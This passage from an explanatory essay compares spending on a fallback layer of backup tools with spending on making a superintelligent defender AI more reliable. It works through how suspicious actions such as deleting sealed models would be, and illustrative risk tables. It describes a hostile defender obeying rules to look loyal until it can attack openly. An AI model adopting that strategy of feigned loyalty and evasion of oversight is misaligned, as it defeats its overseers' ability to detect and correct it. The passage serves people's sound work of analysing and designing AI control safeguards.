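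With these rules, some actions by the defender would be much more suspicious than others. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that the defender is hostile. If a loyal defender would ask to lock up the virus program 50% of the time and a hostile one 60%, the request would raise their estimate only to about 6%. But if a loyal defender would try to delete the sealed models 1% of the time and a hostile one 20%, an attempt would raise their estimate to about 51%.

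A clever hostile defender would obey the rules and leave the backup tools alone to appear loyal. The rules would therefore protect the tools for as long as the defender needed people's trust, but they could not stop a defender that was ready to attack openly.

If a protected item turns out to be dangerous after all, the rules would prevent a loyal defender from removing it quickly. The defender could still warn the custodians, who could lock the item up themselves.

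### Would the effort do more good on the defender?

Money and skilled people that go into the fallback layer could instead make the defender more reliable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest comparing the relative reduction in risk from each option. They also note that each layer becomes harder to improve as people spend more on it, so a large enough budget is usually best spread over several layers.

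Suppose a fixed budget could halve the chance of every kind of defender failure. Spent on the fallback layer, it would prevent 80% of the catastrophes from outages, 50% of those from missed threats and 5% of those from hostile failures. Because the first money does the most good, half the budget would cut defender failures by 40%, and the other half would let the tools prevent 70%, 40% and 3% of the three kinds of catastrophe. With a 10% risk of catastrophe to begin with, the results depend on where that risk comes from:

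| Spending | Remaining risk if outages cause 4 points, missed threats 3 and hostile failures 3 | Remaining risk if outages cause 1 point, missed threats 1 and hostile failures 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All on the defender | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All on the fallback layer | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Half on each | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Splitting the budget is clearly best in the first case. If hostile failure is the main danger, spending everything on the defender is slightly better, because the tools do so little against it. Overconfidence could also reverse the result in the first case. If having a backup made the defender's builders careless enough to raise the chance of every kind of failure by half, the risk under the split budget would rise from 3.5% to 5.3%, which is worse than spending everything on the defender.

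The two projects compete more for money than for people. Few researchers can work on making a superintelligence trustworthy, and moving them to the fallback layer could be a serious loss. But installing air filters, storing food and running drills require different skills. Some of this work would also offset part of its cost even without a catastrophe, since cleaner air can reduce ordinary infections and secure software prevents ordinary crime.
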